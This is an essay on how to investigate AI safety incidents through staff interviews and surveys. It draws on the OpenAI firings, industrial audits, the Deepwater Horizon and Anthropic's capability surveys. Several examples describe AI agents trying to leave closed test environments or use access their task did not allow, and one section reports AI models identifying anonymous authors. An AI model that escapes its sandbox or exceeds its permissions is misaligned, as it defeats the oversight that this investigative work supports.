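OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that each of the fired researchers had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a public note on October 9, it described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter covered. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the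 note, in which OpenAI also said that it generally keeps employment matters private. The company supported the letter's call to keep working with outside assessors and said it was finalising contracts with some.

Several facts are undisputed. OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time, citing their handling of information. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, one as METR's main technical contact. Wang had been able to open an executive's email. But OpenAI has not publicly said what information they mishandled or which rules they broke, and METR declined to comment to NPR.

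The evidence doesn't settle who is right. One would expect a company to dismiss three outspoken safety staff together if it wanted to silence them, but also if it had found a single set of improperly shared documents. Korbak was given no written reasons, which looks bad for OpenAI, but an employer can have legal reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and the three had spoken out before without losing their jobs. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* takes its title from the reaction of Representative Greg Casar, who promised to demand answers from the company without waiting for the details.

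The case may affect later interviews whichever account is right. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for talking to outside investigators or for their views on safety, and the next interviewee has good reason to say little. If OpenAI is right, employees can still be fired for how they share information, and colleagues don't know what the three did wrong. An engineer who wants to follow the rules can't tell whether showing METR a particular chat log would break them. The cautious response is to say less or to clear every answer with a lawyer, which can lead to scripted answers.

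The letter's writers reported that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They were in a position to hear this but also had an interest in saying it, and nobody has published a before-and-after measure of what OpenAI staff tell investigators. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whether or not their report is accurate.

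Existing law might not have helped the researchers much. METR is not on California's list of recipients for protected disclosures, so a claim based only on conversations with it would be weak. Warnings to managers about monitoring could be protected, but only if they met SB 53's high threshold or concerned a breach of the law.

### What a written promise should contain

The investigator can promise confidentiality, but only the company can release staff from its contracts or agree not to dismiss them, so both should sign. Every interviewee should have a copy before the first question. It should include these terms:

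1. The company names the investigators and releases staff from every confidentiality agreement for conversations with them. It lists any exceptions, such as customers' data.
2. If an employee shares something on that list by mistake, the investigator deletes it and the company takes no action. OpenAI said in its October note that it forgives good-faith mistakes, and a written term would let staff rely on that.
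3. The company will not dismiss or demote anyone, cancel their equity, withdraw visa sponsorship or give a worse reference because they took part or declined to. This covers contractors, former staff and whoever acts as the investigators' contact inside the company, as Korbak did.
4. If the company disciplines or dismisses a participant within a year of the inquiry, it gives the reasons in writing, and an independent person whom both sides accept can check the evidence. The details can stay private.
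5. The investigator explains who will see the notes and when they will be destroyed, and asks permission before publishing anything that colleagues could trace to one person.
6. The investigator admits that a court or agency may be able to demand the notes, and agrees to warn the employee first if the law allows.
7. The company will not punish honest mistakes or decisions made in good faith that come to light in an interview. Destroying evidence and causing deliberate harm are excluded. The promise does not bind prosecutors or regulators, and it should state this plainly.
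8. Employees can still go to the authorities and can bring their own lawyer, whom the company pays for.

Employees should also be able to enforce these terms themselves. If only the investigator can, an engineer who loses a job six months later has to depend on METR to take up the case, and METR will have its own relationship with the company to consider.

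## Conducting the interview and recognising evasive or rehearsed answers

A signed promise may get an engineer to agree to an interview, but what they say in it also depends on the order of the questions. "Did anyone want to stop the test?" tells the engineer that the investigator suspects somebody did. If it comes in the first five minutes, the engineer can shape the rest of the interview around it. Interviews therefore work best when they start broad and narrow down:

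1. The investigator explains the purpose of the inquiry, goes through the signed promise, and asks what the employee has already read or discussed about the incident.
2. The employee gives a free account. "Tell me about that night, from when you came on duty" is enough of a prompt, and the investigator doesn't interrupt, even during long pauses.
3. Open follow-up questions pick up things the employee has mentioned: "You said you had a look at it. What did you look at?"
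4. Specific questions cover whatever is still missing, such as whether anyone suggested stopping.
5. The investigator shows the employee logs and messages and asks them to explain, correct or add to their account.

When two people conduct an interview, one of them can easily spoil this order by asking a specific question during the free account. Human Factors 101's *Investigative interviewing* describes an interviewer who always agrees an approach with the rest of the team beforehand.

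### When to show documents

Suppose an investigator has a chat message from 1:52 a.m. in which one engineer asks another, "should we kill this?" If the investigator shows it at the start of the interview, the engineer who received it can give an account that explains the message and nothing else. They might say that a colleague raised the question and they talked it through, which fits the message but could leave out a ten-minute argument on the phone. The investigator also can't learn whether the engineer would have mentioned the message unprompted, which would have helped show how much else they were leaving out.

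Information that arrives before the interview can also change what an honest witness reports. In *The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool (SAW-IT)*, MacLean, Gabbert and Hope (2019) showed students a video in which a forklift truck hit at least one pedestrian at a blind corner. The students then read a file about the driver's safety record. Those who read that the record was poor attributed 47% of the cause to the driver, on average, compared with 27% among those who read that it was clean. An investigator could influence witnesses in the same way by mentioning that the on-call engineer had missed alerts before, or by handing round the company's own write-up.

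But holding documents back has drawbacks. An engineer who worked 40 night shifts that spring may not know which one the investigator means, and may describe a typical night instead. Some memories come back only when a person sees the relevant message. Someone who gets a time wrong and then sees the log may feel that the investigator set a trap, and may tell colleagues who have interviews the next day.

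It is usually best to show documents late, but in the same interview. The investigator can say at the start that documents will follow and that most people correct something when they see them. The notes should separate what the employee said before seeing the documents from what they said afterwards. If nothing seemed unusual to the employee on the night in question, the investigator can begin with something that identifies that night without giving away the answer, such as the on-call rota or the name of the test.

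### An invented interview

Maya, a hypothetical engineer, was on call when a monitoring tool raised an alert that an agent was trying to reach the internet from a closed test. She acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but nobody acted on it until morning. The investigator has heard her free account and now asks what happened after the alert.

"I acknowledged it, had a look, and it seemed fine to leave till morning," Maya says. This is reticence, because she has left out that she rang a colleague, Tom, who told her not to worry about it. "Is that everything?" would be a poor next question because she could say yes. The investigator could instead ask, "Can you take me through the time between acknowledging it and deciding to leave it? What did you open, and who did you speak to, if anyone?" Maya would have to lie to keep Tom out of it, which most people find harder than leaving something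 out.

Maya mentions the call, so the investigator asks who decided that the alert could wait. "Network alerts belong to infrastructure," she replies. "They could tell you how those get prioritised." This sounds helpful but deflects the question. The investigator can accept the suggestion and ask again: "Thanks, I'll ask them about that. On that night, who decided it could wait?" If she deflects again, the investigator can ask whether something makes the question difficult to answer, as she may be worried about getting Tom into trouble.

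Maya says that she and Tom decided together, and the investigator asks why. Maya answers, "Based on the information available at the time, the team assessed that the alert presented no elevated risk." Few people talk like this about their own evening, so the answer is probably scripted, although it could still be true. If the investigator challenges it, Maya will probably repeat it. The investigator should instead ask for the details behind it, such as "What information did you have?" and "What was on your screen?"

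Maya hesitates, then says she never opened the alert. There had been about forty like it that week, and every one she checked had been a false alarm. This is embarrassing, which may be why she used the prepared sentence, but it is the most useful thing she has said. It suggests that the company needs to fix its alerts and that other engineers may be ignoring them too. She might not have admitted it if the investigator had accused her of a cover-up.

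### Helping witnesses remember

Some engineers will have nothing to hide but will have forgotten a lot. In a survey cited by MacLean and colleagues, 186 Canadian industrial investigators estimated that workers' testimony made up about 60% of the evidence they collected. The share is probably lower at AI companies, which keep detailed logs.

The *cognitive interview* is a set of memory aids that the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed to help police question witnesses. Human Factors 101 notes that many safety investigation agencies now use it. The interviewer asks the witness to:

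- picture the scene again, including where they were and how they felt
- report everything, however trivial it seems
- go through events in a different order, for example backwards from the end
- describe what someone else there could have seen

An engineer might start by recalling which windows were open on their screen and what they were doing just before the alert. The last technique needs care because it can encourage guessing.

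*The cognitive interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) combined 25 years of experiments and found a large increase in correct details and a smaller increase in errors. MacLean and colleagues describe the benefit as comparable to the effect size of 1.20 that other researchers found for a written version that police give to witnesses. If the number of details follows a bell curve, an effect of that size means the average witness who gets this help reports more correct details than about 88% of witnesses who don't.

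MacLean, Gabbert and Hope adapted the police form for workplace incidents and tested it in their forklift experiment. Witnesses who used the adapted form pictured the scene, wrote down everything they could remember without guessing, drew a sketch, and used a checklist of equipment, procedures, surroundings and people to see what they had missed. They reported an average of 20.0 correct details, compared with 14.3 for witnesses who used a standard incident form. In both groups, about 85% of the reported details were correct.

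Witnesses who used the new form also gave more opinions, an average of 10.9 compared with 4.0. An opinion such as "everyone was exhausted that week" could be the most useful line in an account of an AI safety incident, but the investigator should record it as an opinion and ask what the person saw that led to it.

An earlier experiment found that this kind of help can reduce accuracy. MacLean, Stinson and colleagues (2011), in *Improving workplace incident investigations by enhancing memory recall*, showed 196 people a video of a simulated workplace incident. Those who filled in a form based on memory research recalled more accurate details than those who used a standard form, but a larger share of what they reported was wrong. Some participants discussed the incident with fellow witnesses first, but this made no significant difference to their reports. That is mildly reassuring for investigators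 who arrive after a team has talked, though discussing a video is very different from spending days with colleagues on a shared write-up.

A form like this would suit the notes that staff write before their team's review meeting. It also seems to help in later interviews. In a review of 15 studies of the police form, also cited by MacLean and colleagues, witnesses who had filled it in gave more correct details when interviewed again, with an effect size of 0.92.

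These techniques help witnesses remember, but they do little to persuade a witness who has decided to withhold something, such as a colleague's involvement. The students in the forklift experiment took part for course credit and had no job at stake or friend to protect. MacLean and colleagues acknowledge that workers may be uncomfortable giving details if these could affect their employment, or if they or a close colleague were partly responsible. They suggest telling witnesses, when it is true, that nobody will use the information to impose penalties.

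### Coached workers in clothing factories

Some of the best evidence on rehearsed answers comes from factories that make clothes for international brands. Many brands rely on *social audits*, private inspections of working conditions in which auditors usually interview workers. A factory that does badly may lose orders, so some managers tell workers what to say.

Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) gathered workers' accounts of such deception from nearly 20 factories and mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. A worker in India who had started at 15 said staff told her to memorise a false date of birth. Two workers at a Malaysian factory said managers called a meeting the day before an audit and asked them to say, falsely, that they had been repaid their recruitment fees. Recruiters in Bangladesh filmed people stating that they had paid nothing for their jobs, and threatened to cancel the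 flight of anyone who refused.

Besides fearing their managers, some workers told Transparentem they went along with it because they feared buyers would cancel orders, which would put their own jobs at risk. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) quotes a worker who was being sexually harassed and wanted it to stop, but did not want other workers to lose their jobs because of an honest answer. Confidentiality would not have solved this, because the factory could lose its orders even if nobody knew who had talked. An AI engineer who expects an honest account to delay a launch faces a milder version of the same problem.

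It is hard to say how common coaching is. Transparentem cites a 2018 survey in which 40% of 203 auditors said they had met workers who seemed coached. Each auditor may have interviewed hundreds of workers, so this figure does not show what share of workers had been coached. It also leaves out any coaching the auditors did not notice. In a 2016 survey of workers at 18 garment factories in Myanmar, 20% said they had been told to hide children during inspections.

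Auditors have found ways to get past prepared answers by asking indirect questions. Hla Tun, an auditor in Thailand and Myanmar, told Human Rights Watch that coached workers claim to work eight hours a day with no overtime. Hla Tun then asks whether they went to the pagoda on Sunday. Workers who were sewing that day may not have prepared an answer. Similarly, if an AI team says that it reviews every alert within an hour, an investigator could ask who reviews them while the person on call is asleep.

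Where the interview takes place also matters. Human Rights Watch's *Sexual Harassment in Garment Factories* (2019) analysed 50 audit reports and found that auditors had held every interview at the factory, where supervisors could see who left the production line. Almost all the reports recorded no abuse, although verbal abuse is widespread in the industry.

Transparentem interviews workers away from the factory and without their employer's knowledge. After it shared its findings on child labour in Myanmar, buyers commissioned their own audits, which found no current workers under 18. The factories may have sent young workers away by then, and one company conceded that part of a factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15. AI staff also need to talk privately, which means using a personal phone or laptop and keeping the interview off the company calendar.

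### Audits compared with anonymous surveys

Better Work, a programme run by the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation, has used both interviews and anonymous surveys to ask about sexual harassment. Its staff question workers during unannounced two-day factory visits. Independent researchers have also given workers tablets with headphones so that they could hear recorded questions and answer without being overheard.

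Better Work's *Sexual harassment at work* (2019) reports that about four in five of the Indonesian workers surveyed called sexual harassment or touching a concern in their factory, though not all of them had necessarily experienced it. In Cambodia, about 23% of 1,588 workers said that supervisors or managers had offered them benefits in exchange for sexual favours or a relationship. *Ending violence in the workplace* (Rossi, 2018) reports that factory visits rarely detected harassment definitively. Neither publication gives both survey and visit results for the same factories, so we can't calculate how much the interviews missed.

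Figures published by ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, allow a rough estimate of how often audits miss sexual harassment. According to Human Rights Watch, 28% of Indian workers in ELEVATE's surveys said they had experienced sexual harassment, while only 0.8% of its audits there detected inhumane treatment, a category that includes it. The first figure is a share of workers and the second is a share of audits, so they can't be compared directly. But if 28% of workers are affected and all factories are the same size, at least 28% of factories must have an affected worker. (The share would be exactly 28% only if everyone in those factories were affected.) Audits that detected harassment in at most 0.8% of factories would then have missed it in at least 97% of the factories where it occurred.

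This estimate assumes that the surveyed workers were typical of the audited factories and were describing their current jobs, and Human Rights Watch does not say whether they were. But the gap was even wider in Bangladesh, where 30% of surveyed workers had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment, while the audits reported inhumane treatment at a rate of 0.18%.

The gap comes partly from workers' silence and partly from pressure on auditors. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that factories and brands ask for "objective" evidence before they accept a serious finding. One auditor submitted a report with more than 20 findings and got it back with nine, because the brand wanted the factory to pass. An AI company's incident report could also leave out something an employee described clearly in an interview. Investigators should therefore record interviewees' allegations separately from the report's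 conclusions.

Many workers also declined to answer the harassment question in Better Work's anonymous surveys. In 2012, the programme decided to offer factories help with preventing harassment whether or not its visits had found any. AI companies could treat some problems the same way, for example by making it easier for engineers to stop a test even if no one has admitted feeling unable to do so.

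### Judging whether an answer is scripted

A former representative of a European clothing brand told Human Rights Watch that coached workers' answers are "all the same". Identical answers are a reason to look further, but they and other signs of a script can also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Several people use the same unusual phrase | They read the same write-up, or the note-taker summarised them all in the same words | Ask where the phrase comes from, and compare recordings instead of notes |
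| Everyone leaves out the same event | Few of them saw it, or the shared write-up left it out | Ask each person what they knew before they read the write-up |
| An account loses detail away from the main story | The person was there for only part of it, or has forgotten | Ask about something uncontroversial from the same shift |

Answers in different interview reports can match because of the interviewer's wording. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh Social Audits Shortchange Workers* (2023) found that some auditors had copied stock language about workers' freedom to organise from other factories' reports. Anyone comparing those reports might have concluded that the workers had agreed on their answers beforehand.

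A shared omission can be stronger evidence than a shared phrase. Suppose five engineers all heard an argument about stopping a test, and each would independently have a 60% chance of mentioning it in a free account. The chance that none of them mentions it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If none does, they probably did not decide independently what to include, but they may all have relied on a write-up that left out the argument rather than agreed to hide it.

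Questions about uncontroversial details help distinguish forgetting from withholding. If an engineer remembers what they ate and which bug they were fixing at midnight but nothing about the ten minutes after the alert, forgetting becomes a less likely explanation, though still a possible one, since people don't remember everything equally well.

One of Transparentem's cases shows why these tests are seldom conclusive. At a factory in Malaysia, staff kept migrant workers' passports in guarded lockers and gave the workers keys. Some workers said the keys were there to fool auditors and they couldn't use them freely. Two said staff had coached them on what to tell auditors about the passports. An auditor could have asked when each worker last opened their locker, and why. But the manufacturer said workers could get their passports at any time, and an assessor hired by one of its buyers found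 no evidence of deception. Some workers who gave the approved answer may have been telling the truth.

Lawyers can also make honest people sound rehearsed. Before an interview, a lawyer may review documents with an employee and advise them not to guess and to answer only the question asked, but may not tell them to lie. An engineer who follows this advice will give short, careful answers that look much like reluctance to talk. The investigator can ask which documents the engineer has read and whom they have talked to about the incident, but should not ask what their lawyer advised, because that advice is normally privileged.

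Investigators should give little weight to whether someone looks nervous. An engineer whose visa depends on the job may fidget while telling the truth, and one who has told the same story to three managers may be calm while leaving something out. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 review of lie-detection experiments found that people do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. Those experiments tested judgements made without special aids, so the finding doesn't apply to comparing an account with logs. Interview notes should record what a person said, without adding that they "seemed evasive".

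### AI interviewers

An AI interviewer could question a whole team on the same afternoon, before their accounts converge, and ask everyone the same questions. It might also get more information out of them. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, reports an experiment in which an AI voice system elicited more hiring-relevant information from job applicants than human recruiters did. But job applicants want an interviewer to know about their strengths, so the result may not apply to an engineer who would rather not reveal that they ignored an alert.

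A 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues comes closer to testing whether people disclose uncomfortable things to a machine. Participants talked to a virtual interviewer on a screen, and those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing things than those who believed a person did. But their employers weren't involved. AI company staff know that a conversation with an AI system can leave a transcript and that somebody administers the system. If they think their employer may keep the transcript, an AI interviewer could make them more cautious than a human taking notes by hand.

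Many workers were unwilling to answer even on Better Work's anonymous tablets, and an AI interviewer that knows which employee it is questioning offers less protection than the tablets did.

Investigators who want to use an AI interviewer should run it on a system the company can't access, tell staff who will keep the transcripts and for how long, and let anyone choose a human instead. The AI interviewer would probably be most useful for first accounts, which need few follow-up questions, and a human could then read them and interview people like Maya the next day. Recognising an evasive answer takes some scepticism, and in August the team investigating the Hugging Face incident found its AI analysis too credulous about the agents' reasoning.

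## Writing a survey that counts incidents

An investigator can ask a follow-up question when an employee gives a vague answer in an interview, but not in a survey. A poorly worded survey question can therefore produce hundreds of vague answers.

### Attitudes and events

Many workplace safety surveys measure attitudes by having staff rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "I can raise safety concerns without fear." For questions about events, staff give a number instead. They might answer a question such as "In the last 60 days, how many times did you see an AI agent try to leave its test environment?"

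Attitude questions are useful for comparing teams. If 90% of one team and 50% of another agree that they can raise concerns, an investigator should trust the second team's incident log less. But the answers don't show whether anything went wrong. An engineer who has never had a concern can sincerely agree with the statement, and so can one who reported three incidents last month and was thanked.

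Event questions can show how often staff see a problem and whether it is becoming more common. They can also measure under-reporting if the survey asks whether anyone reported each event. If staff describe 40 escape attempts and say that nobody reported 30 of them, the company's log may be missing three quarters of them, though the company still has to find out why. Event questions are riskier to answer, because a truthful answer may show that the company had a problem and that staff knew about it.

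### Rewriting a weak question

"Have you seen any AI safety incidents recently?" sounds clear enough, but two engineers who saw the same things could easily answer it differently.

| Wording | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "seen" | Could include a story heard at lunch | Ask what the person saw directly, live or in a log |
| "any" | One event and fifty get the same answer | Ask for a number |
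| "AI safety incidents" | Some staff will leave out near misses | Describe one kind of event in plain words |
| "recently" | Could mean a week or a year | Give a start date |
| Yes or no | "No" covers people who saw nothing and people who had no chance to see anything | Offer separate options |

In a survey sent out on November 30, the question could become:

> Since October 1 (the last 60 days), how many times did you personally see an AI agent use, or try to use, a password, file or network connection that its task did not allow? Count events you saw live or in a log, even if they caused no harm or someone had already reported them. Leave out tests designed to provoke this behaviour.
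>
> - Number of times: ___
> - I did not see this
> - My work gave me no chance to see this
> - I'm not sure
> - I prefer not to answer

The third option can change the result a great deal. If 30 of 600 respondents saw such an event, the rate is 5%. But if only 150 of the 600 work with agents, the rate among people who could have seen one is 20%.

This question covers one kind of incident, so a full survey needs several like it. The time window also has to suit the event. People forget minor things within weeks, and they sometimes place an older event inside the window because it feels recent. Sixty days is reasonable for behaviour that staff see every month, but a company might go years without a serious break-in, so it makes sense to ask about break-ins over a longer period.

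Several employees may report the same incident. If one engineer saw one incident, four saw another and five saw a third, the survey will record ten sightings of three incidents. One remedy is to ask how many people at the company saw each event, and to count each sighting as one divided by that number. The total is then 1 + (4 × 1/4) + (5 × 1/5) = 3. This works only if witnesses know roughly how many others there were. If 60% of staff answer, and those who saw incidents are as likely to answer as anyone else, dividing the total by 0.6 corrects for the missing answers on average.

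### NASA's survey of pilots

NASA tried to count safety events this way on a large scale. Its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service grew out of a White House commission on aviation safety, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). A survey of randomly chosen pilots could in principle show how common a problem was, which voluntary reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System couldn't do.

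From April 2001 to December 2004, interviewers telephoned tens of thousands of pilots and asked how much they had flown and how many times they had experienced particular events. Most of the pilots they reached agreed to take part. Early on, the project split its sample of airline pilots to compare interviewing each pilot once with interviewing the same pilots repeatedly, according to the National Research Council.

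NASA did little with the results. AeroSafety World's *Questionnaire trouble* (2009) suggests that they would probably have stayed neglected if the Associated Press hadn't requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. NASA refused in 2007, arguing in part that the findings could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. After members of Congress objected, it released the data on December 31 that year, but removed or altered some details to protect the pilots' identities, which also made the data harder to analyse.

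NASA then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to assess the project. The council's committee of aviation and survey experts did not object to surveying pilots but found serious faults in how NASA had done it. Some questions were vague or combined events of very different seriousness. The sample contained too many pilots of large airliners. Some pilots gave implausible numbers, which nobody checked during the calls. The survey was meant to measure how often events happened and whether they were becoming more common, but the committee recommended that nobody use the public data for either purpose.

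A good response rate could not make up for these faults. Most would have been easy to fix at the start, for example by having the interviewer's software flag any number above a set limit. An online survey at an AI company could do the same with a message such as "You entered 400. Is that right?" It should accept the number if the person confirms it, because an engineer who reads agent logs all day might have seen 400 attempts.

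The dispute over release could easily recur at an AI company, which has even more reason than NASA to worry about how the results will look. The company and whoever runs the survey should therefore agree in writing what they will publish and when, and tell staff before they decide what to write.

### The Baker Panel at BP's refineries

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 170 others. The US Chemical Safety Board recommended an independent review of BP's safety culture, and former Secretary of State James Baker led the panel that conducted it. According to Rodriguez (2011), the review drew on interviews, refinery visits, a survey and company documents. The Independent reported that the panel interviewed more than 700 BP employees, from hourly workers to the chief executive.

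The survey was mainly about attitudes to *process safety*, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical leaks, as opposed to falls and other injuries to individual workers. The distinction mattered because BP had been paying much more attention to ordinary injuries, and a refinery can have few of those and still be at high risk of an explosion.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) summarises the findings of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). The panel concluded that BP had not made process safety a core value or created a trusting and open environment at its US refineries. BP also had not always provided enough money and people for process safety, or given it enough weight in management decisions. The panel found that the refineries did not share a common safety culture, so one average for all of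 BP's refinery staff could have hidden differences between sites.

If workers at one refinery said in the survey that managers ignored hazards, the panel could ask about this in interviews and look for the hazards in maintenance records. These checks made its conclusions much stronger than survey percentages alone would have been.

BP responded with a new system for managing risk, but the Chemical Safety Board found that the system's introduction lagged behind the planning and drilling of the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, which blew out in 2010. Rodriguez surveyed 384 readers with an interest in process safety and found that few of their organisations had used the panel's questionnaire themselves.

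### The Transocean survey before the Deepwater Horizon disaster

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that drilled the Macondo well for BP. After four fatal accidents, it hired the engineering firm Lloyd's Register to review its safety culture. The reviewers surveyed and interviewed hundreds of employees onshore and on four rigs, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. They were on the Deepwater Horizon from March 12 to 16, 2010. On April 20 the well blew out, killing 11 people, including nine Transocean employees.

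The crew's answers about speaking up on safety differed greatly depending on the question. Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) reports that more than 97% of workers felt encouraged to suggest safety improvements. But only 46.3% felt they could report a risky situation they had caused, such as by dropping an object from a height, "without any fear of reprisal", according to the review as quoted by CNN in *Study* (Chernoff, 2010). If the reviewers had asked only about suggestions, they would have missed the fear of admitting mistakes.

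The National Commission describes what seems to be the same result differently, writing that 46% of the crew thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. That would make fear a minority view, whereas Chernoff's quotation implies that 53.7% did not agree they could report without fear. The quotation is probably the better guide because it gives the review's own words and fits Government Executive's account, though a separate question could have produced a similar number. Published survey results should include the exact question and the full set of answers.

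In a written comment, one worker described being "petrified" of dropping anything, for fear of being fired rather than of someone getting hurt, according to *From a Transocean Survey* (2010), a blog post that reproduces part of a New York Times article. The reviewers traced this fear to decisions made in Houston rather than by leaders on the rig. They also learned that many workers had entered fake data in Transocean's system for tracking safety observations, which gave the company a distorted picture. The survey thus revealed that another of the company's safety measures was unreliable, which counting the entries could not have shown.

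The Bend Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010) reports that workers on the rig also said they "often saw unsafe behaviors", and that 15% told the reviewers there were not always enough people to do the work safely. Nearly 40% said the company investigated past problems to assign blame, according to Energy Voice.

Despite all this, the reviewers judged the rig's safety culture to be "robust, largely fair, and inclusive". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later criticised this reliance on workers' perceptions. The crew felt good about safety partly because few people had lost working time to injuries, but that was a poor measure of the risk of a blowout. They also thought Transocean's planning process for risky tasks was sound, but the board found that the company hadn't carried it out properly at Macondo. The reviewers themselves had warned that crews "don't always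 know what they don't know". AI staff could likewise trust a monitoring tool that misses most of what agents do.

The survey results seem to have led to few changes before the accident. The company's summary for its North American division is dated July 2, more than ten weeks after the blowout, and the public learned of the findings from the press later that month. None of the published answers predicted the blowout, so faster action on the survey might not have prevented it. But an AI company should decide beforehand who will read urgent answers while the survey is open, because it needs to know the same day if someone reports that an agent has access to a system it shouldn't.

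### Anthropic's surveys of its own researchers

Anthropic has used small staff surveys to help decide how dangerous its new models are. The surveys asked about a model's abilities rather than incidents, but they show how a survey's wording and handling can affect its result. In February 2026, the company had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher, a threshold that would trigger additional safety requirements. The model had done so well on most of the relevant automated tests that the company could no longer use them to rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

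Anthropic reports the initial answers in the model's system card, the document that describes its testing. Eleven people thought replacement was unlikely even with three months of improvements to the tools around the model. Three thought it likely with such improvements, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reports that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Elsewhere the card gives the result as none of the 16 respondents.

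It made sense to contact the five respondents because some had given answers that were hard to reconcile, for example that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. People misread questions, and it would be odd to leave an obvious misunderstanding in the data.

Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied more risk. Follow-up of this kind can only lower the count, even if every conversation is completely fair. Suppose 4 of 16 people believe that a model can replace a researcher, and a quarter of each group, believers and non-believers, misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey then records six people saying yes, three of them by mistake. If the company talks to those six, it will correct the three mistakes and report three. That is closer to the true number, four, than six was, but it is too low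 because nobody spoke to the believer who mistakenly said no.

Employees might also feel more pressure to give a low-risk answer in a conversation than on a form, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It also learned that one of the five never directly said that the threshold had not been met. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report accordingly.

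METR thought some problems with the questionnaire were more serious than the follow-up. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it near zero, so even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low. Staff were also told at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question was introduced as being about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option for chances below 1% or a space to enter any percentage. It agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

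Anthropic next surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it didn't talk to them. It based its decision mainly on its experience of using the model, and said the survey was consistent with the model being unable to replace such an employee. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that Anthropic should have asked whether the answers ruled out that the model could do so, and thought they did not.

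Before any follow-up, five of 16 respondents (31%) had given such answers about Opus 4.6, close to the five of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview. Most of the apparent change in opinion at Anthropic, from none of 16 to five of 18 in the headline results, comes from the decision not to follow up on the Mythos Preview answers. The groups were small and the answer options may have differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why a company should publish the first answers alongside any corrected ones.

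Following up with respondents by name would do more harm in a survey about incidents than in other surveys. If an employee reports a dismissed alert and the company then asks them what they meant, they will learn that the survey isn't anonymous and will probably tell colleagues. It is safer to test the questions on a few people first, so that fewer respondents misread them. If some answers are still unclear, the company can send everyone the same clarifying question, or invite anyone who wants to explain an answer to contact an outside researcher.

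### How an anonymous survey can reveal names

Ong and Weiss found that students admitted far more when promised anonymity than when promised confidentiality, so companies have good reason to call their surveys anonymous. But many promises of anonymity are easy to break, sometimes by accident.

Background questions are the most common weak point in a survey's anonymity. Suppose a company of 1,000 people has 25 teams, and its survey asks for each person's team, length of service (four options) and job level (five options). That makes 25 × 4 × 5 = 500 possible combinations, with an average of two people in each. Anyone with the staff list could often work out who gave an answer without seeing a name.

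Companies often try to protect anonymity by withholding results for small groups, but readers can sometimes recover them by subtraction. For example, a department of 30 people might have one team of 26 and another of four. If the company withholds the smaller team's result but reports that seven people in the department saw an incident, including four in the larger team, then three of the smaller team's four members must have said yes. A minimum group size also fails to protect people when everyone in a group gives the same answer. If the results show that all 12 members of a team said their manager dismissed an alert, the manager knows what each of them said.

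The survey link can also reveal who gave which answers. Many survey tools send each employee a personal link, so that nobody answers twice and reminders go only to people who haven't answered. That link connects the answers to a name, even if the form has no field for one. A shared link is better, but if staff have to log in with a work account or use a company laptop, the company may still have a record of who opened the form and when. An outside organisation could hand out single-use codes at random, without recording who got which, and let people answer from their own phones. Reminders would then have to go to everyone.

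Written comments are the hardest answers to keep anonymous. Colleagues may recognise a favourite phrase, and AI models have made it much easier to search for clues. In January 2026 the computer scientist Tianshi Li reported that widely available models with web search could link several interviews that Anthropic had published without names to papers by the scientists interviewed. The following month Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that AI agents could identify people behind pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, from their posts.

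An employer could identify a commenter more easily than these researchers did, because it knows that the author is on its staff and has years of their messages to compare with the comment. Asking an AI model to rewrite comments would hide some habits of style, but Li's scientists were identified through the work they described. An engineer who writes about the night the backup cluster failed would be just as easy to identify, even if a model had rewritten the comment.

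The surest way to protect respondents is to leave out comment boxes and ask only for numbers and fixed choices, but this loses the detail that made the Transocean workers' comments so useful. As a compromise, an outside researcher could read the comments and pass on only a summary, along with reworded versions of anything urgent. Investigators could also use a garbled survey, which changes some answers at random, so that a "yes" traced to a person would not prove that the person gave that answer.

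### People who do not answer

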